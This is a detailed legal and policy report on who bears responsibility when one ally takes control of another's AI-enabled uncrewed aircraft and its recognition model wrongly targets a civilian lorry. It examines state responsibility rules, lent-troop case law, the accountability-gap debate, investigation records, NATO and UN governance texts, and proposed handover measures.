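Article 6 of the 2001 Articles on State Responsibility appears to fit loans between states. When one state places an organ at another's disposal, and the organ exercises the receiving state's governmental authority, its conduct is attributed to the receiving state alone. In its commentary, the International Law Commission interprets this rule narrowly. The organ must act with the receiving state's consent, for its purposes and under its "exclusive direction and control", with no instructions from the sending state.

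In the Chevreau case, a British consul in Persia lost some papers while temporarily in charge of the French consulate. The arbitrator held that the British government was not responsible for his negligence in that role. By contrast, when Italy policed illegal migration at sea under an agreement with Albania, its conduct was not attributed to Albania. Military cooperation usually resembles the Italian case, since forces sent to help an ally normally stay under their own government's authority.

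Article 6 does not cover an aircraft lent without its crew, because the aircraft is equipment, not an organ. The commentary defines the persons and entities covered as natural or legal persons, such as an office holder, a department or another public body. C is still responsible, because the pilot who used the aircraft was already C's own organ.

The article may still apply to people who come with the machine. Suppose A lends C a technician who works in C's operations room, takes orders only from C and configures the aircraft for C's missions. That technician's mistakes could be attributable to C alone. A remains responsible for its maintainers and ground crew, who still take orders from A. If someone acts on joint instructions from both governments, the conduct is attributable to both.

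It makes more sense to look for the human decisions and ask whose officials made them than to count an aircraft with enough autonomy as a lent crew. One could argue for the latter because the aircraft's software now does work that people used to do, and this would bring the faulty recognition into the analysis. But C could never have exclusive direction of software that A maintains and B retrains, so the aircraft would remain A's organ, and A would be responsible for every shot that C's pilot ordered.

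That approach is also difficult to apply when a task outlasts the handover. Suppose A's crew tells the aircraft to attack any launcher it finds in the valley, hands it over to C's pilot, and the software fires 30 seconds later. The strike looks like A's act, because A's crew gave the order and C's pilot has barely had time to read it. If the aircraft fires 20 minutes later, after the pilot has seen the task and left it running, C has in practice adopted the decision, although A's order still contributed. Both states may then be responsible. No fixed interval separates these cases, so allies have good reason to cancel any existing permission to attack when they hand over control, even if other tasks continue.

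### What the owner and the developer may owe

A supplied the aircraft and B the model, so both helped C carry out the strike. Under Article 16, a state is responsible for aiding another state's wrongful act only if it knew the circumstances of that act and the act would also have been wrongful if the helper had committed it. The commentary adds that the helper must have intended to facilitate the wrongful conduct, and that a state giving aid does not normally take on the risk that the recipient will misuse it.

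A did not know that the model confused lorries with launchers, so Article 16 does not apply to A. It also fits B poorly, even if B's engineers knew. They would have known of a risk that C's forces would hit a lorry, but they did not intend it. If B learned during the operation that C was hitting lorries and continued to supply the same model, the case that B aided or assisted C would be much stronger, though B could still dispute the intent.

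B might be responsible for its own failure to warn. In 1946, British warships struck mines in Albanian waters. The International Court of Justice (ICJ) held Albania responsible, even though it had not laid the mines, because it knew or should have known about them and failed to warn the ships. But Albania's duty concerned its own waters, and it is much less clear that a software supplier owes a similar duty to civilians abroad. The Geneva Conventions oblige states to "ensure respect" for their rules, but governments disagree about how far this extends to the conduct of allies. B could therefore face the least legal risk even if it knew the most about the danger.

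When several states are responsible for the same wrongful act, Article 47 lets the injured state pursue each of them, though it cannot recover more than its total loss. The responsible states may seek contributions from each other. Nauru sued Australia alone over phosphate mining on land that Australia, Britain and New Zealand had jointly administered. Australia agreed to pay an amount matching the whole claim, and the other two later agreed to contribute. But Article 47 covers only a single shared wrong. If C failed to verify its target and B failed to give a warning, those are separate wrongs, and a court would assess each nation on its own conduct.

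Suing A or B would also be difficult. The ICJ will not decide a case that requires it first to rule on whether an absent state acted lawfully, unless that state consents. A claim that A or B aided C's wrongful act depends on whether C acted wrongly, so C could block the claim by refusing consent. The victims' state could more easily sue C directly, if C accepted the court's jurisdiction.

Allies can agree in advance how to divide the cost of compensation. The UN's model agreement with countries that provide peacekeepers makes the UN liable to third parties, but lets it recover the money from the contributing country if that country's personnel were grossly negligent or committed wilful misconduct. A, B and C could adopt a version in which C compensates victims and recovers the money from B if B negligently failed to disclose an error it knew about. They could also borrow a rule from the 1972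 convention on damage by space objects, under which two jointly liable states split the cost equally if nobody can establish how far each was at fault. Such an agreement would not bind the victims, because two parties cannot contract away a third party's rights. The International Law Commission makes this point about loans of troops in its *Draft Articles on the Responsibility of International Organizations* (2011).

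### How courts have treated lent troops

The air commander in the example works for NATO, so the strike might also be attributable to the alliance. Article 7 of the 2011 articles covers organs that a state lends to an international organisation while keeping some authority over them. Their conduct is attributable to the organisation if the organisation "exercises effective control over that conduct". The test is whether the organisation actually controlled the particular act, so a transfer order is useful evidence but not conclusive.

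"Effective control" under Article 7 concerns which of two institutions a soldier was acting for, whereas command responsibility depends on whether an officer could have stopped or punished a subordinate's crime. Tactical control differs from both because it is only the authority that an order conferred.

Courts developed the law on lent forces mainly in cases about Kosovo, Iraq and Srebrenica.

| Case and court | Test used | Result |
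|---|---|---|
| Behrami and Saramati, European Court of Human Rights, 2007 | Whether the UN Security Council kept "ultimate authority and control" | Conduct belonged to the UN, so the court could not hear the claims |
| Al-Jedda, House of Lords, 2007 | Whether the UN had effective command and control | Detention belonged to Britain, but the claimant lost on another ground |
| Al-Jedda, European Court of Human Rights, 2011 | Whether the UN had either effective control or ultimate authority | Detention belonged to Britain and broke the human rights convention |
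| Nuhanović, District Court of The Hague, 2008 | Whether the Dutch government had told its troops to ignore or defy UN orders | Not enough evidence, so the conduct belonged to the UN |
| Nuhanović, Court of Appeal (2011) and Supreme Court (2013) | Effective control over the conduct, which the appeal court took to include power to prevent it | Conduct belonged to the Netherlands, which was liable |
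| Mothers of Srebrenica, Dutch Supreme Court, 2019 | Effective control by the Dutch state | Netherlands liable for 10% of the losses linked to about 350 men |

Behrami concerned two boys who found unexploded cluster bomblets in Kosovo. One died and the other was badly injured, and the family blamed French troops for failing to clear the site. Saramati concerned a man detained by the NATO-led force. The European Court recognised that NATO had operational command of the force, but it attributed the detention to the UN because the Security Council had authorised the force and kept ultimate authority. The International Law Commission objected that ultimate control hardly implies any part in the act itself, and that operational control would seem more significant. In 2008, the UN Secretary-General said the UN was responsible in Kosovo only to the extent of its effective operational control.

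British troops interned Al-Jedda in Basra, in a detention centre that only British forces controlled. The House of Lords distinguished his case from Behrami, and the European Court later found that the UN had neither kind of control over what the troops did. If C's operation had a Security Council mandate, C might still cite Behrami to argue that its pilot's strike was attributable to the UN. That argument looks weak after Al-Jedda, at least where a national pilot chose the target.

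#### Srebrenica

In July 1995, Bosnian Serb forces captured Srebrenica, an enclave under UN protection, and murdered about 8,000 men and boys. Many people had taken refuge in the compound of Dutchbat, the Dutch battalion in the UN force. Hasan Nuhanović was a UN interpreter who also worked for Dutchbat, according to the District Court judgment in the ICRC's casebook. Dutchbat made his parents and younger brother leave the compound, and Bosnian Serb forces killed them.

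The Dutch government argued that Dutchbat became an organ of the UN when it came under UN command and control, according to the Nuhanovic Foundation's *Nuhanovic vs the State of the Netherlands*. The District Court largely agreed. The Court of Appeal instead considered who could have prevented the evictions. Nollkaemper's *Dual Attribution* identifies effective control as the appeal court's test. The appeal court held the Netherlands liable for the deaths of three men, including Nuhanović's father and brother, in two related cases. It did not hold the state liable for his mother's death, because Dutchbat could not have foreseen that the attackers would kill a woman.

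The Supreme Court upheld this in 2013. It applied Article 7 of the 2011 articles because the Netherlands had kept disciplinary powers and criminal jurisdiction over its troops, as Opinio Juris' *Supreme Court Decision Rendered in Dutchbat Case* (2013) explains. The UN and the Netherlands could both have effective control over the same conduct, according to the International Crimes Database's *The State of the Netherlands v. Hasan Nuhanović*, so the judges did not need to decide whether the UN also had effective control. The UN has immunity in national courts, so the state that sent the troops may be the only party victims can sue.

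The government also asked courts to show restraint in judging what troops did on a peace mission. In a press release, the Supreme Court of the Netherlands (2013) explained that such restraint would leave courts with virtually no scope to assess a contingent's conduct. Judges must still make allowance for decisions that soldiers made under great pressure in a war. That allowance would help C's pilot much more than C's planners, who had a day or more to ask about the model.

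The Mothers of Srebrenica, an association of victims' relatives, brought a broader claim. The Dutch Supreme Court (Hoge Raad, 2019) again considered the transfer of command and control to the UN and the meaning of effective control. It held the state liable to the relatives of about 350 men whom Dutchbat had sent out of the compound without offering them the chance to stay. Because it put the men's chance of surviving if they had stayed at 10%, it limited the state's liability to 10% of the relatives' losses. A court could use a similar method for the lorry. If a warning from B would have had a one-in-three chance of stopping the attack, B might owe a third of the damages, assuming it had a duty to warn.

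#### Applying these cases to the aircraft

These rulings are more useful for dividing responsibility between C and NATO than between C and A. C kept disciplinary power over its pilot, so Article 7 is the relevant rule. NATO has the stronger link to the strike if the air commander chose the lorry and ordered the attack, but C has the stronger link if the commander only assigned the valley and the pilot chose the target. If C's government had to approve each attack by telephone, its control would be clearer still. A UN inquiry into the 1990s operation in Somalia found that the UN commander lacked effective control of several contingents because they kept seeking orders from home before obeying his.

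Suppose A can recall the aircraft or lock its weapons from its own station, and does neither. That power probably does not give A effective control over the strike, even though the Dutch appeal court emphasised the power to prevent harm. The Dutch courts used the effective control test to decide whether Dutch soldiers were acting for the Netherlands, whereas C's pilot never belonged to A. A broader reading of the test would give owners a reason to leave out the recall function to avoid liability. A's power to intervene matters mainly to A's own conduct, for instance if its crew watched the aircraft approach a lorry, recognised the mistake and did nothing.

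### Is there an accountability gap?

On these facts, probably nobody goes to prison for the two deaths. Some philosophers and campaigners see this as a defect of autonomous weapons. Robert Sparrow made the best-known version of the argument in 2007. He argued that if a machine's choices are unpredictable, it is unfair to blame the programmer, who may have warned users of the risk, or the commander, whose orders did not determine what the machine did. He also argued that punishing the machine would be meaningless. He concluded that using such weapons would be wrong, because a just war requires somebody to answer for deaths.

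The argument fits C's pilot quite well. It would be unfair to blame the pilot, who had no warning and no practical way to test the label. But Sparrow's argument depends on nobody being able to predict the machine's choice, and B's engineers might have predicted this one. People failed to pass the engineers' knowledge on to the pilot. A crewed weapon can fail for the same reason, as happened over Iraq in 1994, when the radar aircraft's crew had information about the helicopters that the fighter pilots lacked. Sparrow's argument would be stronger if the model had made a mistake that no reasonable test could have revealed.

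Filler, in *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* (2026), argues the opposite, that any gap results from "deliberate or negligent institutional choice" and is not inherent in the technology. In his view, weapons have never had intentions, and responsibility has always belonged to the people who authorise their use. He compares a commander with a ship's captain who is asleep when her ship collides with another through negligence. The US Navy still relieves her of command, because she was responsible for building a crew that could act properly without her.

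Filler would also hold commanders to a demanding standard before anyone used the aircraft. He writes that a commander who cannot explain when a system is reliable "has not earned the authority to delegate lethal action to it". If training data no longer match the place where the system operates, he blames the person who relied on its certification. Under that standard, the air commander should not have let C's pilot use the model against vehicles without evidence that it was reliable in that valley. The rule is sound, and it identifies a decision that a named officer could have made differently.

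The comparison with a ship is weaker after a transfer. A captain can train the crew, inspect the engines and remove a careless officer. The NATO air commander has no power over B's engineers and may have no right to see their test results. Filler's principle that responsibility follows authority works best when one institution has authority over the whole system. A, B and C each have part of that authority, and B's part includes knowledge of the system but not command of it. Filler's captain also loses her post without becoming a criminal. Such professional responsibility can be strict because the penalty is limited, but it does not close the gap that Sparrow's supporters see in criminal law.

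Others look for responsibility earlier, when people design, test and approve a system. Filler partly agrees. He holds developers responsible for foreseeable design limits, operators for judgements in context, commanders for authorising use, and states for the rules. He notes that the United States and several allies increasingly define control by whether a system behaves as its commander intended, not by whether someone can interrupt it. On this view, most of the important decisions about the lorry came before take-off.

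A mid-mission transfer complicates this view because the earlier decisions concerned a different user. A's lawyers may have approved the aircraft for A's crews on a desert front line, and B's engineers may have tested the model for that purpose. Neither group decided that C's pilot could use the aircraft in a wooded valley, so everyone involved in the earlier decisions could truthfully say they had not approved this use. Allies could prevent that by treating approval of the transfer as a new decision, made by one named official after reviewing the test evidence and the intended area of use. The air commander would be a natural choice, provided A and B had agreed to share the evidence with that officer.

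Filler's position fits this case best of the three, because officials chose to permit the transfer without passing on what B knew. His confidence that responsibility stays clear is less convincing, because that happens only if the nations assign it before the flight and investigators can later find out what each nation knew.

### What an investigator would need

An investigator has to reconstruct what the software did and what several organisations told each other. With the records below, the investigator could answer most of the questions in this case.

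| Record | What it would establish | Who probably holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Requests for control, with grants, releases and overrides | Who controlled the aircraft and its weapons at each moment | A's module and both control stations |
| Tasks, limits and cancellations | Whether the attack followed A's order or C's | The aircraft and both stations |
| Transfer orders, rules of engagement and caveats | What each person had authority to do | NATO headquarters, A and C |
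| The model file, its version and its alert threshold | Whether the same image produces the same mistake | B, and A if it kept a copy |
| Original sensor data and a recording of the display | What the model received and what the pilot saw | The aircraft and C's station |
| Test results, model cards and messages about known errors | What each nation knew before take-off | Mainly B, with copies in A and C |
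| Radio and telephone recordings | What the crews told each other at the handover | Each nation and NATO headquarters |

The times in these records have to match. At Nogales, investigators could show that the engine lever was in the wrong position one second after control changed consoles. But if the clocks at A's and C's stations were five seconds apart, an attack command that C's pilot sent two seconds after taking control could appear in the combined record as A's. The aircraft's own log should therefore record every handover and weapon command using a single clock.

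Investigators need the exact model file, not just its version number, because B may have replaced the file since the strike and repeating the training may produce a slightly different model. They also need the original image, because a compressed copy from C's display may have lost the detail that led the model to label the lorry a launcher. If teams retrain models during flights, as the AUKUS partners did at Upavon, the aircraft would have to keep a copy of every version it ran and record when it switched.

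Filler recommends tamper-resistant logs and records of how a system reached its decisions. He distinguishes traceability, the ability to reconstruct what happened, from accountability, which requires a person to answer for it. A perfect log might show that the model gave the lorry a score of 0.93 and that the pilot approved the attack four seconds later, but not whether four seconds was reasonable or who decided that the pilot did not need B's test results. Investigators need emails, meeting notes and interviews to find that out. Software can also leave a better record than a human crew would, since no instrument records why an F-15 pilot mistook a Black Hawk for a Hind.

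#### When an ally withholds the evidence

No single nation holds all these records, and each can classify its own. The secrecy rules and supplier contracts that limit what partners share before a flight still apply after a strike like this one. NATO headquarters may hold messages that several members must agree to declassify. Even within one country, the NTSB could not obtain the design details it requested from the agency and manufacturer involved at Nogales.

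Close allies have obstructed each other's inquiries before. In March 2003, American A-10 aircraft attacked a British convoy in Iraq and killed Lance Corporal Matty Hull. The United States would not allow the British coroner to play the cockpit recording at the inquest. The inquest heard what the pilots had said to each other only after *The Sun* published the recording in February 2007. The coroner ruled the killing unlawful the following month. A classified recognition model would probably be harder to obtain than an ordinary cockpit video.

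Secrecy can also leave C unable to meet its own obligations. If C is a party to the European Convention on Human Rights and the convention applies to the strike, C must investigate the deaths effectively. It cannot find out why the model failed if B withholds the model and its training images. An investigator who has only C's records may then focus on the pilot, because C recorded the pilot's actions.

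The nations do not always need to share all their secrets. B could keep the model on its own computers while a small team with security clearance from all three nations ran the original image through it. The team could report whether the mistake recurred and whether B had seen similar mistakes in testing, without publishing the method or the training data. To guard against B supplying a different version, A could record a digital fingerprint of the model file at installation, and the team could compare it with the fingerprint of the file B supplied.

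The nations would need to settle this before the aircraft flies, because B has little reason to agree to it once people have died. They could also agree that a nation that withholds a relevant record pays the compensation, whatever the remaining evidence suggests about fault. B could then keep its secrets, but it would have to compensate the lorry driver's family itself, rather than leaving C to pay or the family with nothing.

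## What common tests and rules have allies proposed?

Allies have agreed on principles, data standards and joint exercises, most of which concern how a nation builds or uses its own AI. The table lists the main ones, except STANAG 4586, which covers control messages. No published agreement between allies appears to settle in advance who pays when a partner withholds a recognition model.

| Mechanism | What it requires | Whom it binds | Change of controller | Use so far |
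|---|---|---|---|---|
| NATO principles of responsible use, 2021 | Lawful, explainable and reliable AI that people can switch off and answer for | NATO members, politically | Not mentioned | Starting point for NATO's later work on AI |
| NATO Data and AI Review Board, 2022 | A common certification standard for responsible AI | Nobody directly | Not among its announced tasks | Unclear whether any system has a certificate |
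| NATO Autonomy Guidelines for Practitioners, 2023 | Shared terms and a list of points to consider | Nobody, advice only | Unclear | Unclear |
| US-UK counter-drone data standard, 2026 | Common data standards | Suppliers to an American marketplace | Not part of it | Declaration of intent signed by March 2026 |
| F-35 interfly agreement | Australia lets American squadron pilots fly its aircraft | The two air forces | Yes, before take-off | Flights during exercises in Australia |
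| Political Declaration, 2023 | Legal reviews, training, and tests within defined uses | Endorsing states, politically | Not mentioned | Left to national policy |
| REAIM summits, from 2023 | Voluntary principles on military AI | Endorsing states, politically | No specific rule | Three summits |
| UN weapons talks, 2026 | Draft elements on lawful use, human control and legal review | Nobody yet | Absent from the December 2025 draft | Two more years of drafting |

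### NATO's principles and guidance

NATO members adopted six principles of responsible use in 2021 with the alliance's first AI strategy, which they revised in 2024. *The Tactical Governance of Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (Persi Paoli and Afina, 2025) lists four of them: explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. The other two are lawfulness, and responsibility and accountability.

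The reliability principle is the most useful to a receiving unit. Under it, an AI application should have explicit, well-defined use cases, and nations should test it within them throughout its life. If A tested its aircraft for its own crews over a desert, a flight by C's pilot over a wooded valley is arguably a new use case that needs new tests. This is an inference, since the principle does not mention who controls the system.

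NATO's defence ministers set up the Data and AI Review Board in October 2022 to help put the principles into practice. The board began work on a certification standard in February 2023 and aimed to finish it that year. A certificate would help C only if it named the model version and the test conditions, because C's pilot would learn nothing about lorries from a general finding that A runs a responsible programme.

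The revised strategy added a plan for a network of test centres across the alliance, including centres linked to DIANA, NATO's innovation accelerator. This is the nearest NATO has come to common tests of AI. B's engineers could test a retrained model at a site that A and C both trust, but C would still have to decide whether to accept the results.

The Autonomy Guidelines for Practitioners, from December 2023, are more modest. Anderson describes them as a common lexicon and a practical list of considerations for designers who are increasing a platform's autonomy. An autonomy task force in NATO's working group on uncrewed aircraft also meets regularly to develop an ethical framework. Shared terms could be valuable because crews from two nations need one agreed word for an aircraft that is searching and another for an aircraft that has permission to attack.

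Anderson's first priority is a common communication architecture that connects surface command posts, existing fighters and the new uncrewed aircraft. He offers the F-35 as a model because 14 NATO members are buying it with common security classifications, technical agreements and shared logistics.

His priority is partly sound, since nobody can take over an aircraft without a link to it. But the architecture needs consensus among 32 members, whereas two allies can exchange test results as soon as both agree. Waiting for the architecture before exchanging results would waste years. The F-35 comparison is also too optimistic, because those 14 countries chose the same aircraft and buyers of uncrewed aircraft may not.

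### Joint development and a shared data standard

In one case, the AUKUS partners have reduced the knowledge gap by building the software together. At Talisman Sabre in July 2025, they ran jointly developed algorithms on an Australian P-8A patrol aircraft for the first time, according to the Australian Department of Defence. The algorithms analysed data from all three nations' sonobuoys, which are floating sensors that listen for submarines. When engineers from every partner have worked on a model, each nation has someone of its own who can explain the model's weaknesses. That would have helped A and C with B's recognition model.

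Under the same partnership, scientists brought four Australian and four American optical clocks to the Naval Research Laboratory in Washington in June and July 2025 and compared them side by side. Allies could test recognition models in a similar way, by running each nation's model on the same set of images that none of the developers had seen. Unlike a clock, a recognition model may perform differently in a desert than in a forest, so the test would need images from every area where a partner expects to fly. The Australian account of AUKUS mentions no arrangement for accepting another partner's test results.

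Britain and the United States have started on a narrower problem, common data standards for counter-drone equipment. Their defence ministries signed a joint declaration of intent to establish these standards, according to *Pentagon, UK MOD to Establish Common Data Standards for Counter-Drone Technologies* (Collins, 2026). An American task force will require the new standard for every system that enters its online marketplace, which listed more than 1,600 systems and components in March 2026. The US Army secretary planned to extend the effort to five more nations.

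A declaration of intent is weaker than an agreement in force, and a data standard does not transfer control of any system. The standard may still change behaviour faster than NATO's principles, because a company that ignores it loses access to buyers. Persi Paoli and Afina recommend using purchasing power this way. They suggest that armed forces write safety and explainability into contracts and explore certification frameworks for AI modelled on existing military specifications for software and cybersecurity. A buyer could also require suppliers to deliver a model card that the buyer may show to named allies. That clause is this report's inference, and it would remove one of the obstacles to telling C's squadron what B knows.

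The marketplace also lets government buyers see performance data on validated products. This helps a country decide what to buy, but C needs data on an aircraft that somebody else already owns.

### Accepting another country's operators

The F-35 interfly agreement is the best recent precedent for letting one nation's crews use another's aircraft. Air Marshal Stephen Chappell, Australia's air force chief, signed it, and an American pilot flew under it at Talisman Sabre in 2025. Trevithick quotes General Schneider describing American pilots from an operational unit getting into Australian F-35s at another exercise, Southern Cross.

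The pilots Australia accepted belonged to an ordinary American squadron. Schneider stressed that they were not exchange pilots, who typically spend a couple of years with the host squadron and learn its procedures there. Australia was therefore relying largely on American training and judgements of who was fit to fly. It also accepted that it could lose an aircraft through a guest's mistake, and Schneider acknowledged "a little bit of a risk". Trevithick does not report what check flights the pilots needed or which government would pay for a crash.

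The arrangement works partly because both air forces fly nearly the same aircraft, and Australia's first F-35 pilots trained alongside Americans in Arizona. Even so, two F-35s can label the same signal differently, because each carries a mission data file that helps it identify radars, and nations do not all use the same files. A guest pilot who distrusts a label can look for other evidence before acting on it.

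The software on A's uncrewed aircraft may already have chosen what to follow by the time C's pilot sees anything. An interfly agreement for such an aircraft would therefore have to specify which software versions guest pilots had trained on and what happens to their permission when the version changes. It would also have to work in flight. A guest F-35 pilot can talk to the host squadron and read the aircraft's maintenance record before take-off, but C's pilot may have only a minute for such checks.

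NATO's older arrangement for air strikes near friendly troops fits the pilot's job better. NATO sets minimum qualifications for the soldiers who direct these strikes, and allies accept one another's controllers. A Dutch controller can direct an American aircraft without having sat in its cockpit, because the controller knows the ground and the aircrew knows the aircraft. An uncrewed aircraft has no aircrew on board, so either C's pilot must learn the aircraft or A's crew must stay on the radio.

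### Declarations and the UN talks

The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023. It is not legally binding, but more than 50 states have endorsed it, including Britain and Australia. Endorsing states commit, among other things, to train personnel who use military AI, or approve its use, so that they understand its limitations. C's pilot uses A's aircraft and the air commander approves its use, so C and its allies would have to train both the pilot and the commander. They would need information from A and B to do that, and the Declaration does not commit states to provide it.

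The REAIM summits on responsible AI in the military domain began in The Hague in the same year. At the third, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries present signed a list of principles, but the United States and China did not. *The Autonomous Conductor?*, an article from the Canadian peace research institute Project Ploughshares, describes both countries as apparently disengaged from many such efforts. For transfers between NATO or AUKUS members, the missing American signature matters far more than the Chinese one, because the United States owns so many of the aircraft and interfaces that its allies might share.

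Talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty with 128 parties, may eventually produce firmer rules. Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* reports that the treaty's expert group agreed on a non-binding text in September 2026 after three years of work. In November, the treaty's review conference gave governmental experts two more years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted that the conference did not agree to negotiate a binding treaty.

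Under the expert group's December 2025 draft for such an instrument, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), states should operate lethal autonomous weapons within "a responsible chain of command and control". The draft has no rule for a mission in which control of a weapon passes from one nation's chain to another's. States would also have to refrain from "transferring" weapons that nobody could use lawfully. That word appears beside manufacturing, acquiring and stockpiling, so it probably means handing over the weapon itself, not temporarily lending control of it.

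Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that the United States, Russia and others weakened the September text in the final session, and that it lost its references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. A July draft included all four, and ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) had urged states to keep them, along with tests in "realistic and variable operational environments". Those references would have given C its best grounds for asking how A's aircraft behaves. NATO members can still rely on their own principles, which cover three of the four.

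How another part of the September text applies could depend on who chose the targets. Before the group adopted the text, the chair said on the record that a "specific group of targets" meant a group identified by the people planning, deciding on or carrying out the attack, such as a particular formation, according to an automatic United Nations transcript. A system that picks objects from a general class still counts as a lethal autonomous weapon. The American directive on autonomous weapons makes a similar distinction. The chair's wording does not require those people to be from one nation, so a formation that A's crew identified might still count as a specific group after C's pilot takes over. But if the formation has dispersed by then, the pilot may in practice be leaving the software to search for a type of vehicle.

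### Five measures for a transfer

None of these texts contains a working procedure for passing control of an AI-enabled weapon to another nation. Five measures, parts of which already exist, would address the failures described so far.

| Measure | Existing basis | What is inference |
|---|---|---|
| Recognise a partner's test evidence | NATO's plan for shared test centres, and American services' acceptance of one another's counter-drone safety reviews | Applying it to a nation that only borrows the system |
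| Qualify operators on a partner's system | The interfly agreement, and training in the UN draft | Tying the qualification to a software version |
| Give a standard handover briefing | Crew checklists and briefings for air strikes | A fixed spoken form for passing AI-enabled aircraft between nations |
| Give notice of model changes | Review of modifications in the UN draft | Telling every nation that may take control |
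| Investigate incidents jointly | Each state's own investigations in the UN draft, and NATO's rules for aircraft accidents | Pooling near misses and wrong labels |

#### Recognising test evidence

Mutual recognition works best for facts. If nation A reports that its model flagged 2% of 10,000 civilian vehicles in a desert, nation C can use that figure even if it disagrees with A's law. C can less easily adopt A's conclusion that the aircraft is safe or lawful, because that conclusion depends on A's treaties and tolerance for risk.

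European military airworthiness authorities have a method for dealing with unequal standards. One authority answers a standard set of questions about its powers, staff and procedures, and another uses the answers to decide which of the first authority's certificates to accept. Allies could add questions about AI, such as whether the testers were independent of the developers and kept the test images secret from them.

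C could then run a small check of its own by showing the model *n* images of different civilian vehicles from its area. If the true rate of false flags were *p*, the chance that the model would flag none of them as a target would be (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to about 5% when *n* is 3/*p*. A run of 150 images with no false flags is therefore fairly good evidence that the rate is below 2%. In the earlier rear-area example, C needed a rate of about 0.09%, which would take about 3,300 images with no false flags to support. The vehicles need to be different because a hundred frames of the same lorry would provide little more evidence than one.

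A squadron could manage the short check before a deployment but probably not the long one. C can reasonably rely on A's large tests to find faults that would appear anywhere, and use its own images to check whether the new area causes an obvious problem. An obvious problem would be enough reason for C to refuse the aircraft for attacks on vehicles. If C finds none, it still has only weak evidence about rare errors and should treat each alert with caution.

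#### Qualifying and briefing the crews

The Nogales crash suggests that hours on a similar aircraft are a poor test of whether someone can take over a particular machine. A qualification for A's aircraft should include handovers in a simulator, some with the wrong settings or an out-of-date lost-link plan. It should also show pilots a mix of the model's correct results and known errors, to guard against over-reliance.

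When B substantially changes target recognition, the qualification should lapse until the pilot has seen what changed. An hour with new examples might be enough. A change to the route planner may need only a written notice.

Before an air strike near friendly troops, the pilot already receives a briefing in a fixed order and reads back the target's position and any restrictions. A handover could use the same format. The crew giving up control would state the current task, any instruction still waiting to run, the limits and weapon locks, the lost-link plan, and the model version and any known errors that matter in that area. The pilot taking control would read back the limits and the lost-link plan. An eighty-word briefing would take about half a minute.

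Half a minute is acceptable on a patrol but may be too long when enemy fighters are close. In that case, both crews could hear the full briefing before take-off, and A's crew would later report only what had changed. The wording needs as much care as the order. If one crew used "Model confirmed" to confirm the version number and the other used it to confirm that the model was working well, the phrase would be as ambiguous as "Tally two" was over Iraq.

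#### Changes to the model

Under the December draft, a state should review any modification that significantly affects how a weapon identifies, selects and engages targets. The draft does not oblige that state to tell a partner. Acheson (2026) reports in *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* that some observers at a consultation the following month asked that modifications to AI systems also trigger new training and technical support.

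Every squadron that may take control of an aircraft has to be told about changes to the aircraft's software. Allies could sort these changes by how much harm they might do. For example, ally A could install a better route planner and inform ally C the next day. If A installed a new recognition model, C's permission to use the aircraft's weapons against ground targets would be suspended until C's squadron confirmed that it had the test results.

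The obvious objection is delay. An enemy can put new nets over its launchers in an afternoon. If each update takes three days to reach C, C's pilots will be using an aircraft they can't fire from or a model the enemy has already learned to fool. A could keep on board the last version that C accepted, and the air commander could choose for each mission between that model, with its known errors, and the new one, with unknown errors. Neither option is good, and a few days' delay may sometimes be the lesser risk.

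Retraining models in flight, as at Upavon, would require the allies to agree beforehand on an automatic test that each new version must pass. The test should set a separate minimum score for each type of vehicle and camouflage, because the average can improve even when the result for one type gets worse.

#### Investigating incidents together

The December draft provides for "effective internal mechanisms" to investigate incidents that may have been unlawful. Internal investigations suit a weapon that one nation owns and uses. If three nations were involved, each would examine its own part and could honestly find that it had followed its own rules.

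NATO's STANAG 3531 agreement covers investigations of accidents that involve more than one member's military aircraft. These safety investigations aim to prevent similar accidents and are separate from disciplinary proceedings, so people have less reason to keep quiet. Allies could extend the practice to recognition errors and agree on the arrangements for evidence before the flight.

Reporting incidents that hurt nobody may bring the larger benefit. If C's pilots report each time the aircraft labels a lorry as a launcher, A and B learn how the model performs in a place where they have never tested it. C could log its uneventful handovers in the same reports. But the reports would show C's partners where it flew and what it looked at, so C has secrets to protect too.

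### Secrecy, cost and dependence

Türkiye, a NATO member, said at the UN talks on 4 September 2026 that nothing in the group's report should be read as requiring states to share proprietary technologies, source code or training data, according to the UN transcript. Its delegate also said that each state should carry out legal reviews under its own obligations, and noted that Türkiye has not joined Additional Protocol I.

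The five measures can accommodate both positions. C needs error rates, a version number and a warning about relevant errors, and can get these without seeing any code. A might give the warning only to cleared pilots and only for the area where they will fly. If B will not allow even that, C's commander can still accept the aircraft as an unarmed scout. A refusal before take-off is useful because the commander then knows not to plan an attack around that aircraft.

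Persi Paoli and Afina observe that states harmonise their internal military rules only as far as this brings a military advantage. On that view, the better argument for persuading a finance ministry to pay for shared tests is that a squadron without test evidence has to ground its ally's aircraft or use it for fewer tasks than the ally bought it to do, whereas an appeal to responsibility will not persuade the ministry.

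A common interface would reduce some of the testing. If allies own five types of uncrewed aircraft and six types of control station, approving every combination separately takes 30 sets of tests. Testing each aircraft and each station once against a common interface takes 11, plus tests on a sample of real pairings to catch what the interface tests miss. This reduces only the testing of the connection between aircraft and station. Evidence on a recognition model still depends on the model and the place where it is used, so a common interface doesn't reduce the testing that model needs.

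The first widely used interface for collaborative combat aircraft could well be American. The US Air Force has planned to buy up to 1,000 of them, according to Anderson, while Britain, Italy and Japan are working on one European-led programme and France, Germany and Spain on another. He also warns that other countries may already have such aircraft in service by the time NATO finishes defining requirements in its four-year planning cycle, which restarted in 2026. To speed up the process, he proposes teams of 10 to 15 officers, engineers and procurement specialists that would turn an idea into a prototype. One of those teams could write a handover procedure and test it in flight with two nations' crews within a year or two.

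Allies that want to move quickly would tend to adopt whatever architecture is ready, but they would then have to trust Washington not to change the interface without warning or withhold encryption keys. NATO could reduce the risk of sudden changes by keeping its own numbered edition of the interface and deciding when members move to a new one, though this would not stop Washington from withholding keys. A European air force could keep flying its own aircraft after American support stopped if it had its own control stations, keys and test data. If it relied on American test results, it would have no independent way to tell whether the next model was safe to arm.
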